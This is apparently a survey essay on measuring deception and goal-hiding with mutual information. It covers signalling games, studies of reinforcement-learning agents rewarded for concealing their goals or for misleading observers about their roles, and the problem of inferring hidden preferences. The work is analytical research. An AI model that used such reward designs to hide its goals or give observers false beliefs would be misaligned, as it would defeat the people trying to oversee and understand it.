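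Fallis and Lewis apply Godfrey-Smith's test by imagining a type sending a signal more and more often, and asking whether the receiver would eventually do better to respond differently. In the mixed system, Amphibious females could signal "Terrestrial" every time and the male would still go to the beach, so the misleading signal counts as harmless. But if they signalled "Amphibious" more than 8/9 of the time, he would become confident enough to take them to the water. The honest signal would then undermine the system, and so count as deceptive under the test. Stability seems to be the wrong thing to measure when the system depends on the receiver not knowing too much.

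Gregory McWhirter's account (2016) compares an individual sender with the population. The receiver knows how senders behave on average but not how this one behaves. A sender misuses a signal if someone who knew her personal policy would give the true state a higher probability, and some false state a lower one, than the receiver does. She deceives if she also benefits. For example, a buyer who always takes apples misuses the signal when she prefers oranges. A seller who expects the usual 90% honesty gives that preference a probability of 0.1, while someone who knew her habits would give it 0.5. McWhirter's comparison is close to that of Alon and colleagues, who use a KL divergence to measure the gap between actual and assumed policy.

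Fallis and Lewis raise two objections. The first is that if all the females in Game 1 follow the mixed system, nobody departs from the average, so nobody misuses a signal. This will persuade only readers who already agree that the mixed system contains deception. The second objection is stronger. Suppose the population's use of a signal moves the receiver's probabilities for three states from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5), and a rogue sends it in the first two states but never in the third. When she sends it in the first state, a receiver who knew how she used it would assign the true state a probability of 1/2 instead of 2/5, so she has misused the signal. But the actual receiver still knows more than he did before, because his probability for the true state has risen from 1/3 to 2/5. He has missed some of what he could have learned, rather than learned something false.

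### One channel, two sets of interests

All of these accounts judge signals one at a time. Martínez (2019), in *Deception as cooperation*, argues that the single signal is the wrong unit. He treats the sender as an encoder and the receiver as a decoder, who together form a channel from states to acts. The sender and receiver care about the resulting code, which is the probability of each act in each state, and a single signal is only a means to it.

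His tool is rate-distortion theory, the part of Shannon's theory that deals with communication when some error is acceptable. It starts from a measure of how bad each act y is in each state s. In a signalling game the payoffs u supply one:

$$d(s,y) = \frac{u_{\max} - u(s,y)}{u_{\max} - u_{\min}}$$

The best outcome has a distortion of 0 and the worst a distortion of 1. The rate-distortion function gives the least mutual information between states and acts that keeps the average distortion at or below D:

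$$R(D) = \min_{p(y|s)\,:\; \mathbb{E}[d(s,y)] \,\le\, D} I(s;y)$$

Suppose there are three equally likely states, one right act for each, and both players want the right act. With no communication, the receiver guesses and is wrong two times in three, so R(2/3) is 0. Always choosing the right act takes the full 1.585 bits. If the players can tolerate one wrong act in ten, 1.016 bits are enough.

When interests differ, each player's payoffs give a separate distortion measure, and the code has to satisfy both. Martínez applies this to Game 1, where no code gives both players their maximum. The best attainable compromises lie on a line between two extremes. One extreme is the vague system, which he calls "Best for Sender". In the other, the male takes Terrestrial females to dry land and all the others to the water. Martínez calls the midpoint of the line "Center".

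The table converts his distortions back into average payoffs. The bits are the mutual information between the female's type and the place.

| Code | Terrestrial | Amphibious | Her payoff | His payoff | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signals | Water | Water | 4.00 | 6.67 | 0 |
| Best for Sender | Beach | Beach | 10.00 | 8.67 | 0.918 |
| Center, Martínez's version | 30% land, 70% beach | 70% water, 30% beach | 7.33 | 9.33 | 0.737 |
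| Center, even mixture | 50% land, 50% beach | 50% water, 50% beach | 7.33 | 9.33 | 0.792 |
| Best for Receiver | Land | Water | 4.67 | 10.00 | 0.918 |

Purely Aquatic females go to the water in every row. Both players do better with any of these codes than with no signals, so Martínez describes the players as cooperating.

In Martínez's version of Center, the female has one signal for each place and the male goes where she indicates. When an Amphibious female sends the beach signal, the probability he assigns to her real type falls from 1/3 to 0.3. Her payoff is 10 instead of 2, and his is 8 instead of 10. The signal is therefore deceptive by Skyrms's definition, and it is also misleading under the logarithmic and Brier rules. But a neutral designer trying to treat both sides fairly could have chosen the same code. Martínez argues that if the sender is manipulating the receiver here, the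 receiver must be manipulating the sender just as much.

The argument is sound against Skyrms but weaker against Fallis and Lewis, because it depends on the 30:70 split. Zack M. Davis's *Comment on 'Deception as Cooperation'* describes another compromise. The female reveals her type with some probability, and otherwise sends a signal that lumps Terrestrial and Amphibious together. If that probability is one half, the payoffs are the same as Center's, but the beach signal now raises the probability of the truth from 1/3 to 1/2, so it isn't misleading by Fallis and Lewis's standard. A fair bargain therefore doesn't require misleading signals. The only advantage of Martínez's version is that it needs slightly fewer bits.

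Martínez also argues from symmetry. Best for Sender and Best for Receiver are both equilibria, lie on the line of best compromises, and transmit 0.918 bits. In Best for Sender, the female withholds a signal that would help the male. In Best for Receiver, the male withholds the beach, which would help the female. Martínez sees no reason to call only the first manipulation. Fallis and Lewis would agree that the vague system isn't deceptive, but they would call the mixed system deceptive, although the male does the same thing in every state under both systems. For Martínez, the two are the same code. Whether they differ depends on whether a false belief matters when nobody acts on it. It may matter later, if the male has to decide something else about the same female.

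Davis uses the example of a public health agency to show what the view leaves out. Masks are scarce and hospitals need them, so the agency advises the public against buying any. If signals are only a means of connecting states to acts, the agency has simply chosen a good code, and the description has no place for "lying". One reader replied that the agency would lose credibility, and with it some influence over how people respond to its next announcement, so the strategy looks good only in a model with a single round. Another pointed out that deceivers depend on the majority of senders, who use a shared code in the ordinary way. Listeners must then put up with being misled, trust everyone less, or work to tell deceivers from other senders. Davis accepts that it may not be straightforward to call a signal in a shared code a lie, but still distinguishes signals shaped to reflect the world from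 signals shaped to control what others do.

### Deception that the receiver already expects

Predatory *Photuris* fireflies answer male *Photinus* fireflies by mimicking the flashes of *Photinus* females, then eat the males that approach. Skyrms considered this an obvious case of deception. In *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, Davis works through a fictional version with numbers. A firefly enters a new area, which holds a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6, and nothing of interest with probability 1/2. At first only mates flash, so a flash guarantees that a mate is present. When a mutant predator starts to flash, a firefly that sees the flash lowers its probability that a predator is present from 1/6 to 0, even though one is there.

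If the prey species adapts to the deception, a flash comes to indicate a mate with probability 2/3 and a predator with probability 1/3. A predator that flashes now raises the probability of a predator from 1/6 to 1/3, so its signal is no longer deceptive by Fallis and Lewis's definition. They accept this in their 2017 paper, saying that the signal seems deceptive but only keeps the prey in the dark, which is sneaky without being misleading.

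Mutual information can rise even as a signal becomes less useful to the firefly. While only mates flash, the flash carries 0.918 bits about what the area contains. Once every predator flashes too, it carries 1 bit, because a flash is now as likely as no flash. The firefly's loss shows up only in the information about whether a mate is present, which falls from 0.918 to 0.459 bits.

Readers of Davis's post made much the same point about single signals. One imagined a population that is 49% good and 51% evil, in which the only liars are evil people who make up 2% of the population. You ask a stranger whether he is good, and he says yes. If he is an evil liar, he has moved you towards the truth in one sense, because the probability that he is an evil liar has risen from 2% to 3.9%. But the probability that he is evil has fallen from 51% to 3.9%. Whether he misled you depends on whether you sort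 people into three kinds (good, evil but honest, and evil liars) or just into good and evil. If you are deciding whether to befriend him, you should use the second grouping. Another reader objected that evil people would all lie if they were strategic. Someone replied that some people might be willing to do evil things, such as kicking puppies, but not to lie.

In a further reply, a reader describes a search for an object that is equally likely to be north, south, east or west of you. A witness knows where it is. Two-thirds of witnesses want to help you, and the rest point the opposite way to hinder you. The object is in the north and a hostile witness says "south". Your probability for north rises from 1/4 to 1/3, but your probability for south rises to 2/3, and you walk directly away from the object. The reader offered this example against Davis, who had measured accuracy by the logarithm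 of the probability of the true state. It is a weaker objection to Fallis and Lewis, who left the choice of measure open. By the Brier rule, your inaccuracy rises from 0.75 to 0.89, so the witness has misled you. But in the firefly case, which started the argument, inaccuracy falls from 1.06 to 0.89 by the same rule, so neither rule counts that signal as misleading.

A different remedy gives signals a meaning separate from the probabilities they produce. Davis reports a proposal by Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett that takes a signal's meaning from the part of the game where sender and receiver want the same thing. Mates and prey both benefit from an honest flash, so the flash means "mate", and it is false when a predator sends it. *Propositional content in signalling systems* similarly suggests that a signal's content is the information it would carry at the nearest equilibrium in which senders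 fully separate the states. Fallis and Lewis (2021) changed their minds about mimicry on similar grounds. In *Animal deception and the content of signals*, they offer their own account of content, on which a mimic does mislead and deceive the receiver. *Deception as Mimicry* goes further and treats deception itself as an instance of mimicry.

These accounts fit ordinary judgement better, but under them the observed frequencies of states and signals no longer determine whether a signal is false. We also need to know which uses of the signal are cooperative, or which equilibrium is nearest, and mutual information does not provide either.

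### Lying without deceiving

The economist Joel Sobel distinguishes lying from deception, two ideas that the firefly case combines. In *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2020), if everyone understands a message to mean that the state belongs to some set, the message is a lie whenever the state is outside that set, regardless of what the receiver concludes from it. A job reference that exaggerates a candidate's ability is therefore a lie even if every employer discounts it correctly, in which case it deceives no one.

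Mutual information can't detect lies in this sense. Sobel shows that when messages don't directly affect payoffs, one can permute the messages in any equilibrium and have the receiver reinterpret them to match. The receiver learns as much as before and acts the same way, but a sender who told the truth may now be lying. Conversely, in Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk, senders can produce every equilibrium outcome with reports that are true but vague.

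Deception, for Sobel, depends on beliefs. He compares the belief that a message produces with the beliefs that other messages would have produced, and gives the prior no special status. Let μ(·|m) be the receiver's belief after message m. In state θ, the message m is deceptive if some other message n would have left θ possible, and

$$\mu(\cdot|m) = p\,\mu(\cdot|n) + (1-p)\,\rho, \qquad 0 \le p < 1$$

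where ρ is a belief that gives the true state no probability at all. In other words, the sender could have induced a better belief and instead induced one that dilutes it with falsehood.

In the mixed system of Game 1, an Amphibious female who signals "Terrestrial" fits Sobel's formula. The male's belief is (7/9, 2/9, 0), which is 2/7 of the belief (2/9, 7/9, 0) that she could have produced by signalling "Amphibious", plus 5/7 of certainty that she is Terrestrial. In the vague system, her only other signal would have convinced him that she was Purely Aquatic, so she doesn't deceive him. Sobel thus agrees with Fallis and Lewis about both systems, but by different reasoning. He would also say that the flashing predator isn't deceptive once the prey has adapted, since the prey would expect nothing there if the predator stayed dark.

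Harm is also distinct from deception. Sobel calls a message damaging if another available message would have led the receiver to a better decision. By this definition, the Amphibious female in the vague system damages the male without deceiving him. If she had falsely signalled that she was Purely Aquatic, he would have taken her to the water and got a payoff of 10 instead of 8.

Sobel's definition depends on messages the sender could have sent, so it can distinguish cases that look identical to an observer. The pooling buyer always chooses an apple, and the seller knows this. If he would have treated an orange as proof that she likes oranges, an orange lover who takes an apple deceives him, because she could have shown him the truth. If he would have ignored an orange too, she could not have changed his mind, so she does not deceive him under this definition. Buyers never take an orange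 in either case, so watching them can't reveal how the seller would have responded to one.

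## What happens when an agent is rewarded for revealing or hiding its goal?

Nobody rewards the buyer in the fruit shop for hiding her taste. In an earlier study, *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (2018), Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues trained an artificial agent, Alice, with mutual information as part of her objective. Alice knows which goal in a game is rewarded, and a second agent, Bob, can find out only by watching her.

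Alice learns by reinforcement, changing her policy by trial and error to raise a score:

$$J = \mathbb{E}[\text{reward}] + \beta\, I$$

Here, I is the mutual information between Alice's goal, G, and her behaviour, so the goal replaces the hidden preference. The coefficient β is unrelated to the inverse temperature in the fruit shop. If β is positive, Alice is rewarded for every bit she reveals, and if it is negative, she is penalised for every bit. The researchers choose the sign, assuming Alice knows beforehand whether Bob is a friend or a rival. She trains alone and has no model of him. Strouse and colleagues think this would suit expensive robots or trading programs, where practising against others is costly or dangerous.

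### What Bob has to see

The score can use either of two quantities. Action information, I(A;G|S), measures how much Alice's action A reveals about her goal G to someone who already knows her current state S, such as her square on a grid. State information, I(S;G), measures how much the state alone reveals about her goal.

Action information suits a Bob who can see both where Alice is and what she does. Strouse and colleagues write it as an average KL divergence:

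$$I(A;G|S) = \sum_g p(g)\sum_s p(s|g)\; D\big(\pi_g(a|s)\,\|\,\pi_0(a|s)\big), \qquad \pi_0(a|s) = \sum_g p(g)\,\pi_g(a|s)$$

The policy π_g is what Alice does when her goal is g. The policy π₀ averages over the goals, so it describes how she appears to behave to an observer who doesn't know her goal. Suppose there are two equally likely goals, and on some square she goes left for one and right for the other. Then π₀ is half left and half right, and each goal-specific policy has a divergence of 1 bit from π₀. If she goes up for both goals, all three policies are the same and the divergence is zero.

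During training, Alice's reward at each step changes by β times this divergence. She therefore learns both to adjust her action on her current square and to head for squares where she can hide or reveal her goal later.

The equation is exact only if Alice's square carries no information about her goal. Otherwise, π₀ should weight each goal by its probability given the square, and using the prior instead makes the average divergence too large. For example, if Alice walks left four times, she can collect the bonus four times, even though Bob could infer her goal from the first step if he knew her policy.

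State information suits an observer who can't see actions, such as someone who can see a robot but not the torques in its joints. It is harder to optimise because Alice has to count how often she visits each state under each goal.

Strouse and colleagues treat both quantities as upper bounds on what Bob can infer, and conclude that if either is zero, he can't guess the goal from the corresponding observations better than chance. For state information, this conclusion is too strong if Bob can remember earlier states. Suppose Alice walks around a ring of squares, clockwise for one goal and anticlockwise for the other, starting anywhere. She visits every square equally often under both goals, so I(S;G) is zero, but Bob can infer her goal from any two successive squares.

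They also argue that when Bob only has to guess which of two goals is right, optimising information is equivalent to optimising his reward. With two goals, a more uncertain belief means a higher chance of error, but the equivalence fails once we average over several beliefs. The half-pooling buyer's choices carry 0.311 bits about her taste, and a seller who guesses from them is wrong 25% of the time. A buyer who follows her taste 80% of the time transmits less information, 0.278 bits, but the seller is wrong only 20% of the time.

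### Two small games

Whether hiding hinders Bob therefore needs to be tested. In the first game, Alice starts on a random square of a 5 × 5 grid whose two top corners are the possible goals. She gains 1 point for reaching the correct corner and loses 1 for reaching the wrong one.

When β is +0.025, Alice moves sideways towards her corner from the first step. When β is −0.025, she goes straight up as far as she can before turning. Both routes are as short as possible, so the information term only affects which of the equally good paths she takes. When β is zero, her policy is an arbitrary mixture of the two.

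The researchers then froze Alice's policy and trained Bob, who could see and remember her moves. For each of the three values of β, they trained five Alices and ten Bobs per Alice, and reported only the best Bob for each Alice. Bob took about 30% longer to reach the goal when Alice hid it than when she revealed it, and Alice reached it first more often, by a similar margin. Results for the Alice trained without an information term fell in between, closer to those for the revealing Alice.

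In the second game, each agent must fetch a key before entering one of two doors, and can carry only one key. Alice can take the key to the correct door, or hide her goal by making a longer trip for a master key that opens both. Bob starts closer to the doors, so he wins if her choice of key reveals which door is correct.

With β at zero or +0.25, Alice never took the master key, and Bob beat or tied her in nearly every episode. With β at −0.25, she learned to fetch the master key in about half of the training runs, and Bob beat or tied the Alices from those runs much less than half the time. So the penalty on information can teach an agent to give up reward in solo training for an advantage it will have only when a rival appears.

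Bob trained on Alice's actual behaviour, so he could learn what her moves meant. His losses show that she kept him uncertain for longer, but not that she gave him a false belief.

### Hiding to order

These experiments show that an agent can learn to hide a goal from an observer it has never modelled. They can't explain why an agent would want to, because the researchers rewarded it for hiding the goal. Low mutual information therefore shows only that training worked, and the evidence that it matters has to come from Bob's behaviour. For Alon and colleagues, low mutual information is itself a finding, because they gave the buyer a model of the seller but didn't reward it for secrecy.

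The two designs also predict different behaviour. The buyer hides her taste only when doing so benefits her, whereas Alice is penalised for each bit she reveals, whether or not anybody could use it against her. In an extreme version of this problem, an agent whose only task is to hide its goal may do nothing, as *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) points out.

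A penalty on mutual information can't teach Alice to act as if she had a different goal, either. Like the inverting buyer, an Alice who always stepped away from her goal first would reveal as much about it as an honest Alice, so training would penalise her just as heavily.

### What later designers reward

*Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* rewards an agent for misleading observers about its role. In its main game, a red player hunts a general whom blue players are trying to rescue, and the blue players can't see who is on which team. For each action, the red player estimates ρ, the factor by which an observer will multiply the probability of her true role. Her bonus is −log ρ, which is positive whenever the action makes that role seem less likely.

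This bonus has a simple relation to the seller's log score. If the observer starts from the correct prior, its average is the seller's gain G with the sign reversed:

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log_2 \rho] = -G = -I(r;a) + \sum_a p(a)\,D\big(p(r|a)\,\|\,q(r|a)\big)$$

The first term on the right is the penalty Alice incurs when β is negative. The second rewards her for observers' false beliefs. When observers know her real policy, the second term is zero and she can gain only by hiding her goal. If they expect her to be honest 90% of the time and she instead inverts her choices 90% of the time, her average reward in the two-taste setting is 2.005 bits.

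*Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* reports that agents given the bonus deceived other agents and got better results. It claims to improve on the earlier method by putting deception into the reward, so that agents can plan for it. This overstates the contrast, since Alice's reward at each step also includes the information term. The difference is that the red player needs a model of what others expect, a requirement Strouse and colleagues set out to avoid.

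Some other methods hide a preference by making behaviour more random. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception*, examine one that makes the policy as random as possible while keeping the expected reward above a chosen floor. Their motivating example is a ranger whose patrols could show poachers where the animals are. They prove that a poacher who knows the ranger's full policy and applies a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning will recover a reward function that ranks all policies in the correct order. This holds for any floor above what purely random patrols would earn. This form of inverse reinforcement learning assumes noisy behaviour, so extra noise looks like a weaker version of the same preferences.

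A majority vote also overcomes random noise in the fruit shop. A buyer who takes her preferred fruit 60% of the time reveals only 0.029 bits per choice, but a seller who goes by the majority of 101 choices will misjudge her preference only about 2% of the time. Instead of random noise, Chirra and colleagues use an "anti-reward" that draws the agent towards poor routes, so that the observer concludes these routes are valuable. They report that this method protected the reward function better than earlier ones, even against two observers designed to allow for deception.

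Random behaviour also did badly in *Information-Theoretic Opacity-Enforcement in Markov Decision Processes* (2024), where the secret is whether the agent ends in a particular kind of state. The observer's conditional entropy about the secret stayed below 0.4 however heavily the researchers weighted randomness. Directly maximising that entropy raised it to 0.930 while still meeting the reward requirement, because the agent could exploit gaps in what the observer sees.

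*The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) encourages an agent to reveal its goal by penalising actions that would be likely under other goals. The agent crosses tunnels containing coloured obstacles and learns to avoid colours that don't belong to its goal. Its performance falls as the penalty grows, whereas Alice could reveal her goal on the open grid without performing worse.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses the mutual information between a goal and the whole sequence of states, which closes the gap in the ring example. In the paper's setting, the goal belongs to a person and an AI assistant shapes the environment. The paper proves that an assistant that maximises this "goal revelation" can't distinguish a working interface from one with its outcomes swapped. For example, if a drinks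 machine serves tea whenever someone orders coffee, and coffee whenever someone orders tea, the drink identifies the order perfectly even though every customer gets the wrong drink.

They also distinguish two reasons why an observer may remain uncertain about an agent's goal. Different goals may lead to the same behaviour, as when a buyer pools by acting the same way whatever their preferences, or different behaviours may lead to outcomes that look alike. Only the first is a property of the agent's policy.

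### What a limited observer can decode

Even when Alice's behaviour carries information, Bob may be unable to extract it. Strouse and colleagues admit this, and give the example of a Bob whose policy is a linear function of what he observes. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) propose a measure that accounts for such limits in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Their example is an encrypted message intercepted from an enemy. The message has high mutual information with the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would break the cipher, but it is useless to someone who can't break it.

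They describe the observer by a set V of prediction rules that he is able to use. Each rule f turns an observation x into probabilities for the goal, and can also produce probabilities when there is no observation, written ∅. The usable information is the improvement that the observation brings to his best available rule:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(x \to G) = \min_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](G)\big] \;-\; \min_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[x](G)\big]$$

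If V contains every possible rule, usable information is ordinary mutual information. For an example of a restricted V, suppose Alice has one of two equally likely goals and takes two steps, each left or right. She chooses the first direction by tossing a coin. Her second step is in the same direction if she has one goal and in the opposite direction if she has the other. Together the steps carry 1 bit about her goal, but neither carries any information about it alone. If Bob can only give each step a weight and add up the weights, as in logistic regression, his best prediction is always 50:50, so his usable information is zero. If a friend tells him only whether the two steps matched, he gets the whole bit.

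The friend has not added any information in Shannon's sense, because the data processing inequality rules that out. The inequality doesn't hold for usable information, which Xu and colleagues show can be created by computation, as in decryption. Usable information also depends on direction, since scrambling a message may be easy and unscrambling it hard. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes a similar point about neural networks, where a highly nonlinear encoding can hold a lot of information that a simple model can't use.

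Usable information can't exceed the mutual information, provided that the observer's rules include the correct prior, and it can't be less than the gain G of any rule he might follow, because it assumes that he picks the best one. It is never negative, since he can ignore the observation, whereas G is negative for a seller who trusts the wrong model. A pointwise version, for single observations, can also be negative. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) interprets a negative value as a case in which the model would have predicted better without the input.

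The drawback of using usable information in training is that someone has to specify V, which amounts to a model of Bob. Without such a model, Alice may earn her full bonus for revealing her goal in a code Bob can't read, or, if she is rewarded for hiding it, take an inefficient detour to conceal something he would never have worked out.

### Messages that nobody uses

An observer may also be able to decode a message but not act on it. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling, in which an agent's messages depend statistically on what it has observed or what it does, from positive listening, in which the messages change how another agent behaves. In the fruit shop, I(r;a) measures signalling, and listening appears as a change in the seller's prices.

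In the main experiment by Lowe and colleagues, two agents saw a new table of random payoffs each round, exchanged messages and then acted at the same time. The researchers measured signalling by the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action. This was clearly higher than it would be for random messages, and one agent seemed to be announcing its moves. They then trained new agents whose messages were replaced by random ones before delivery, so nothing an agent sent could have any effect. To measure listening, they changed messages in games between trained agents and checked whether the receiver's behaviour changed.

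| Payoff table | Signalling, normal messages | Signalling, scrambled messages | Games in which changing the message had almost no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 0.202 | 0.198 | 89.3% |
| 4 × 4 | 0.510 | 0.487 | 97.9% |
| 8 × 8 | 0.541 | 0.597 | 99.9% |

Scrambling the messages made no detectable difference to the signalling, so usefulness can't be why the agents learned to signal. They signalled because their messages and actions came from the same neural network layers. Those layers sorted situations by the action to take, so the messages became correlated with the actions. When the researchers used a separate network for messages, signalling in the 2 × 2 games fell to 0.028. Receivers also had little reason to use the messages, since they could predict the other agent's move about as well from the payoffs alone.

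Mutual information can also mislead someone who is looking for intent, because an agent's behaviour can carry information about its plans as a side effect of how the agent is built. Likewise, a redesign could lower the mutual information even if the agent has not learned to hide its plans.

The test for listening is an intervention. An experimenter could force a buyer who always takes an apple to take an orange and see how the seller responds, which would answer the question Sobel's definition raised about such a buyer. A seller whose prices didn't change would show no positive listening. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey, defines listening more broadly, to include receivers who process a message and then reject it. A skeptical seller who considers the buyer's choice and dismisses it is listening under the survey's definition but not under the original one, and his prices alone can't distinguish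 him from a seller who never looked at the choice.

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents a bonus for changing what other agents do. The bonus is the KL divergence between two sets of probabilities for the other agent's action. The first is conditioned on what the influencing agent actually did, and the second is averaged over what it might have done instead. On average, the bonus equals the mutual information between the agents' actions, and it does not involve a hidden goal.

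Agents with this bonus earned more as a group in two games about harvesting apples, where selfish play is tempting but leaves everyone worse off. In one run, the influential agent moved only when it was going after an apple, so a neighbour could infer from its movement that there was an apple outside the neighbour's view. When Jaques and colleagues added a separate message channel, agents who were influenced more also tended to earn more, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.34 in the two games. They take this as evidence that the messages were useful, since a listener can ignore a message that doesn't help it.

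They add that a liar would lose its influence because their agents meet repeatedly, but that this may not hold for a single meeting. In the fruit shop, the buyer and seller meet only once, and an orange lover's bluff influences the trusting seller's prices at the seller's expense.

Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents directly to signal and listen. A speaker sees a handwritten digit and sends one of 20 symbols to a listener, who sees another digit and must give the sum. Without any bonus, none of 50 runs produced useful communication. Useful communication emerged in 88% of runs with a bonus for positive listening, 98% with a bonus for positive signalling, and all runs with both. It emerged in none when the speaker was rewarded for influence, as Jaques and colleagues had done. Eccles and colleagues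 suggest that a speaker can maximise its influence over a given listener with symbols unrelated to the digit it sees.

Training also went badly when the researchers maximised the mutual information directly, so they instead rewarded variety in the messages overall and kept the randomness in any one situation near a target value. Both agents in these games always receive the same reward. The researchers warn that when interests partly conflict, an agent that signals or listens more becomes easier to exploit.

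## Can mutual information be estimated when the preferences are hidden?

Strouse and colleagues could calculate how much Alice revealed about her goal because their program drew a new goal for each episode from a known distribution. Alon and colleagues had the same advantage in the fruit shop. They treated the simulation as an experiment and set both of its variables, the distance to the apple and the buyer's liking for it.

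Mutual information depends on the joint distribution p(r,a), the probability of each combination of preference and action. Someone running a simulation can compute this distribution directly, and an experimenter can create it by assigning preferences to people. A real shopkeeper sees only the actions, so he has to get the preferences from another source.

He might infer the preferences from those same actions. Suppose he records everyone who takes an apple as an apple lover and everyone who takes an orange as an orange lover. If half his customers take each fruit, he will calculate a mutual information of 1 bit. He would get the same result even if those customers had chosen by tossing a coin, because he is comparing the actions with a copy of themselves.

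Inverse reinforcement learning is a more careful method, but it requires the shopkeeper to assume the policy p(a|r), which is what he wants to measure. If both fruits are 5 steps away, the prior is uniform, and the policy is naive with an inverse temperature of 0.5, the mutual information is 0.54 bits. He could calculate this without observing any customers. He also can't check the inverse temperature by counting apples. In this setup, half the customers take the apple at any inverse temperature, so the totals would be the same for distracted customers whose choices carry only 0.015 bits about their preferences.

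### Wants and habits

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the problem is general. They divide an agent into a reward function, which is what it wants, and a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all the agent's skill and biases. They assume the observer already knows exactly how the agent will act in every situation, so watching it for longer wouldn't help. Even then, every possible reward function fits the behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. The proof is trivial, because a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces this behaviour is compatible with every reward function.

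Suppose half of a shop's customers always take apples and half always take oranges, with both fruits equally far away. At least three explanations fit this behavior.

| Explanation | What the customers like | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| They take the fruit they prefer | Half prefer apples, half prefer oranges | 1 bit |
| They take the fruit they like less | The same, with the two groups swapped | 1 bit |
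| They act from habit | Everyone likes both fruits equally | 0 bits |

The first two explanations would lead the shopkeeper to opposite prices, but they give the same mutual information, which can't detect inversion. Only the habit explanation matters for the measurement, because if it is possible, the data are consistent with any value from 0 to 1 bit.

When several explanations fit, we normally prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and find that this doesn't help. Any explanation has to be detailed enough to generate the behaviour. "She wants to do exactly what she does" needs almost no further detail, whereas a realistic account of a person's wants must also describe her biases, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will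 pay for wine. Reversing an explanation also adds little length, since it takes only two minus signs, one on the reward and one on the planner.

The result about reversal assumes only a programming language in which such simple operations are short. The claim that realistic explanations are more complex than degenerate ones is less secure. It is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence that people disagree about what is rational and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them.

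Watching customers in more situations can help an observer who is choosing from a short list of planners, though it does not solve the general problem. With the apple 1 step away and no noise, one naive buyer in ten walks past it to the orange, while no ToM(1) buyer does. If 30 customers in a row take the apple, which naive buyers would do only 4% of the time, the observer may conclude that the customers are bluffing. But that conclusion relies on the uniform prior, because naive buyers would also all take the near apple in a town where nobody values an orange above 9.

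Armstrong and Mindermann call the extra premises "normative assumptions" because they concern what counts as a sensible preference or a rational choice and can't come from observation alone. People must share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what somebody else wants. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few of them, combined with enough data, could be sufficient.

The shopkeeper can plausibly assume that the final purchase is sincere, since even a strategic buyer then has no later prices to influence. If he fixes his prices in advance, he can treat the purchase as a second, noisy report of the buyer's taste. By the data processing inequality, the mutual information between the walk and the purchase can't exceed I(r;a), provided that the errors in the two choices are independent. Suppose that buyers follow their taste 90% of the time on each occasion. The walk and the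 purchase then agree 82% of the time, and their mutual information is 0.320 bits, below the true I(r;a) of 0.531 bits. If a customer happened to be in the mood for apples all day, the errors would not be independent and the estimate could be too high.

He can get an upper limit on I(r;a) from regular customers by measuring the mutual information between who a customer is and what she takes. If each customer's taste stays the same, I(r;a) can't be larger than this, because her taste is just one of the things that distinguish her from other customers. If they all take apples 60% of the time, the limit is zero, so he knows their choices reveal nothing about their preferences, even though he doesn't know what anyone likes. In the table's example the limit is 1 bit, so I(r;a) could be anything from 0 to 1 bit.

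### Choices that change the answer

Even if an observer knew everyone's taste, he would still have several decisions to make. He would need more than one possible preference, because mutual information is zero when a buyer has one fixed taste, as it is for the gardener with one fixed goal.

He also has to decide how finely to divide the preferences. The naive buyer's choice at distance 5 carries 0.54 bits about her exact liking for apples. If he records only whether she prefers apples or oranges, he finds 0.42 bits. With ten equal bins, he finds 0.53 bits.

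The prior also matters, as it did for the mostly honest buyer. When no prior is credible, computer scientists who study leaks of secret data sometimes report the channel capacity, which is the largest mutual information that any prior could produce. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) describes this as the worst case. The channel here runs from the preference to the action, so it includes the buyer's policy. For the half-pooling buyer, the mutual information is 0.311 bits when the two tastes are equally common, and it reaches the capacity of 0.322 bits when 40% of buyers prefer oranges. Calculating the capacity doesn't require a prior, but it still requires knowing p(a|r).

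Ignoring the context of each choice can also make the estimate too low or too high. Suppose the apple is 1 step away on half of the days and 9 steps away on the others, and the buyers are naive and make no errors. On either kind of day, their choices carry 0.47 bits. An observer who puts all the days into one table finds only 0.20 bits, because most buyers take whichever fruit is near and the table doesn't record which one that was. The estimate is too high if all apple lovers happen to live where apples are near and everybody takes the nearest fruit. The combined table then gives 1 bit, even though someone who knows the distances learns nothing from the choice.

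The policy must also stay stable while he collects data. If buyers take the fruit they prefer 90% of the time through June and the other fruit 90% of the time afterwards, the mutual information estimated from the whole year's records is 0 bits. But anyone who knew the current habit could have learned 0.531 bits about a buyer's preference from each choice.

### Too few customers

The obvious way to estimate mutual information from a table of joint counts is to turn the counts into proportions and put them into the formula. This is called the plug-in estimate, and on average it is too high. Suppose customers choose at random, so the true mutual information is zero. In a small sample, apple lovers will by chance take slightly more or fewer apples than orange lovers, and either difference raises the estimate above zero. These errors can't cancel out, because the estimate is never negative.

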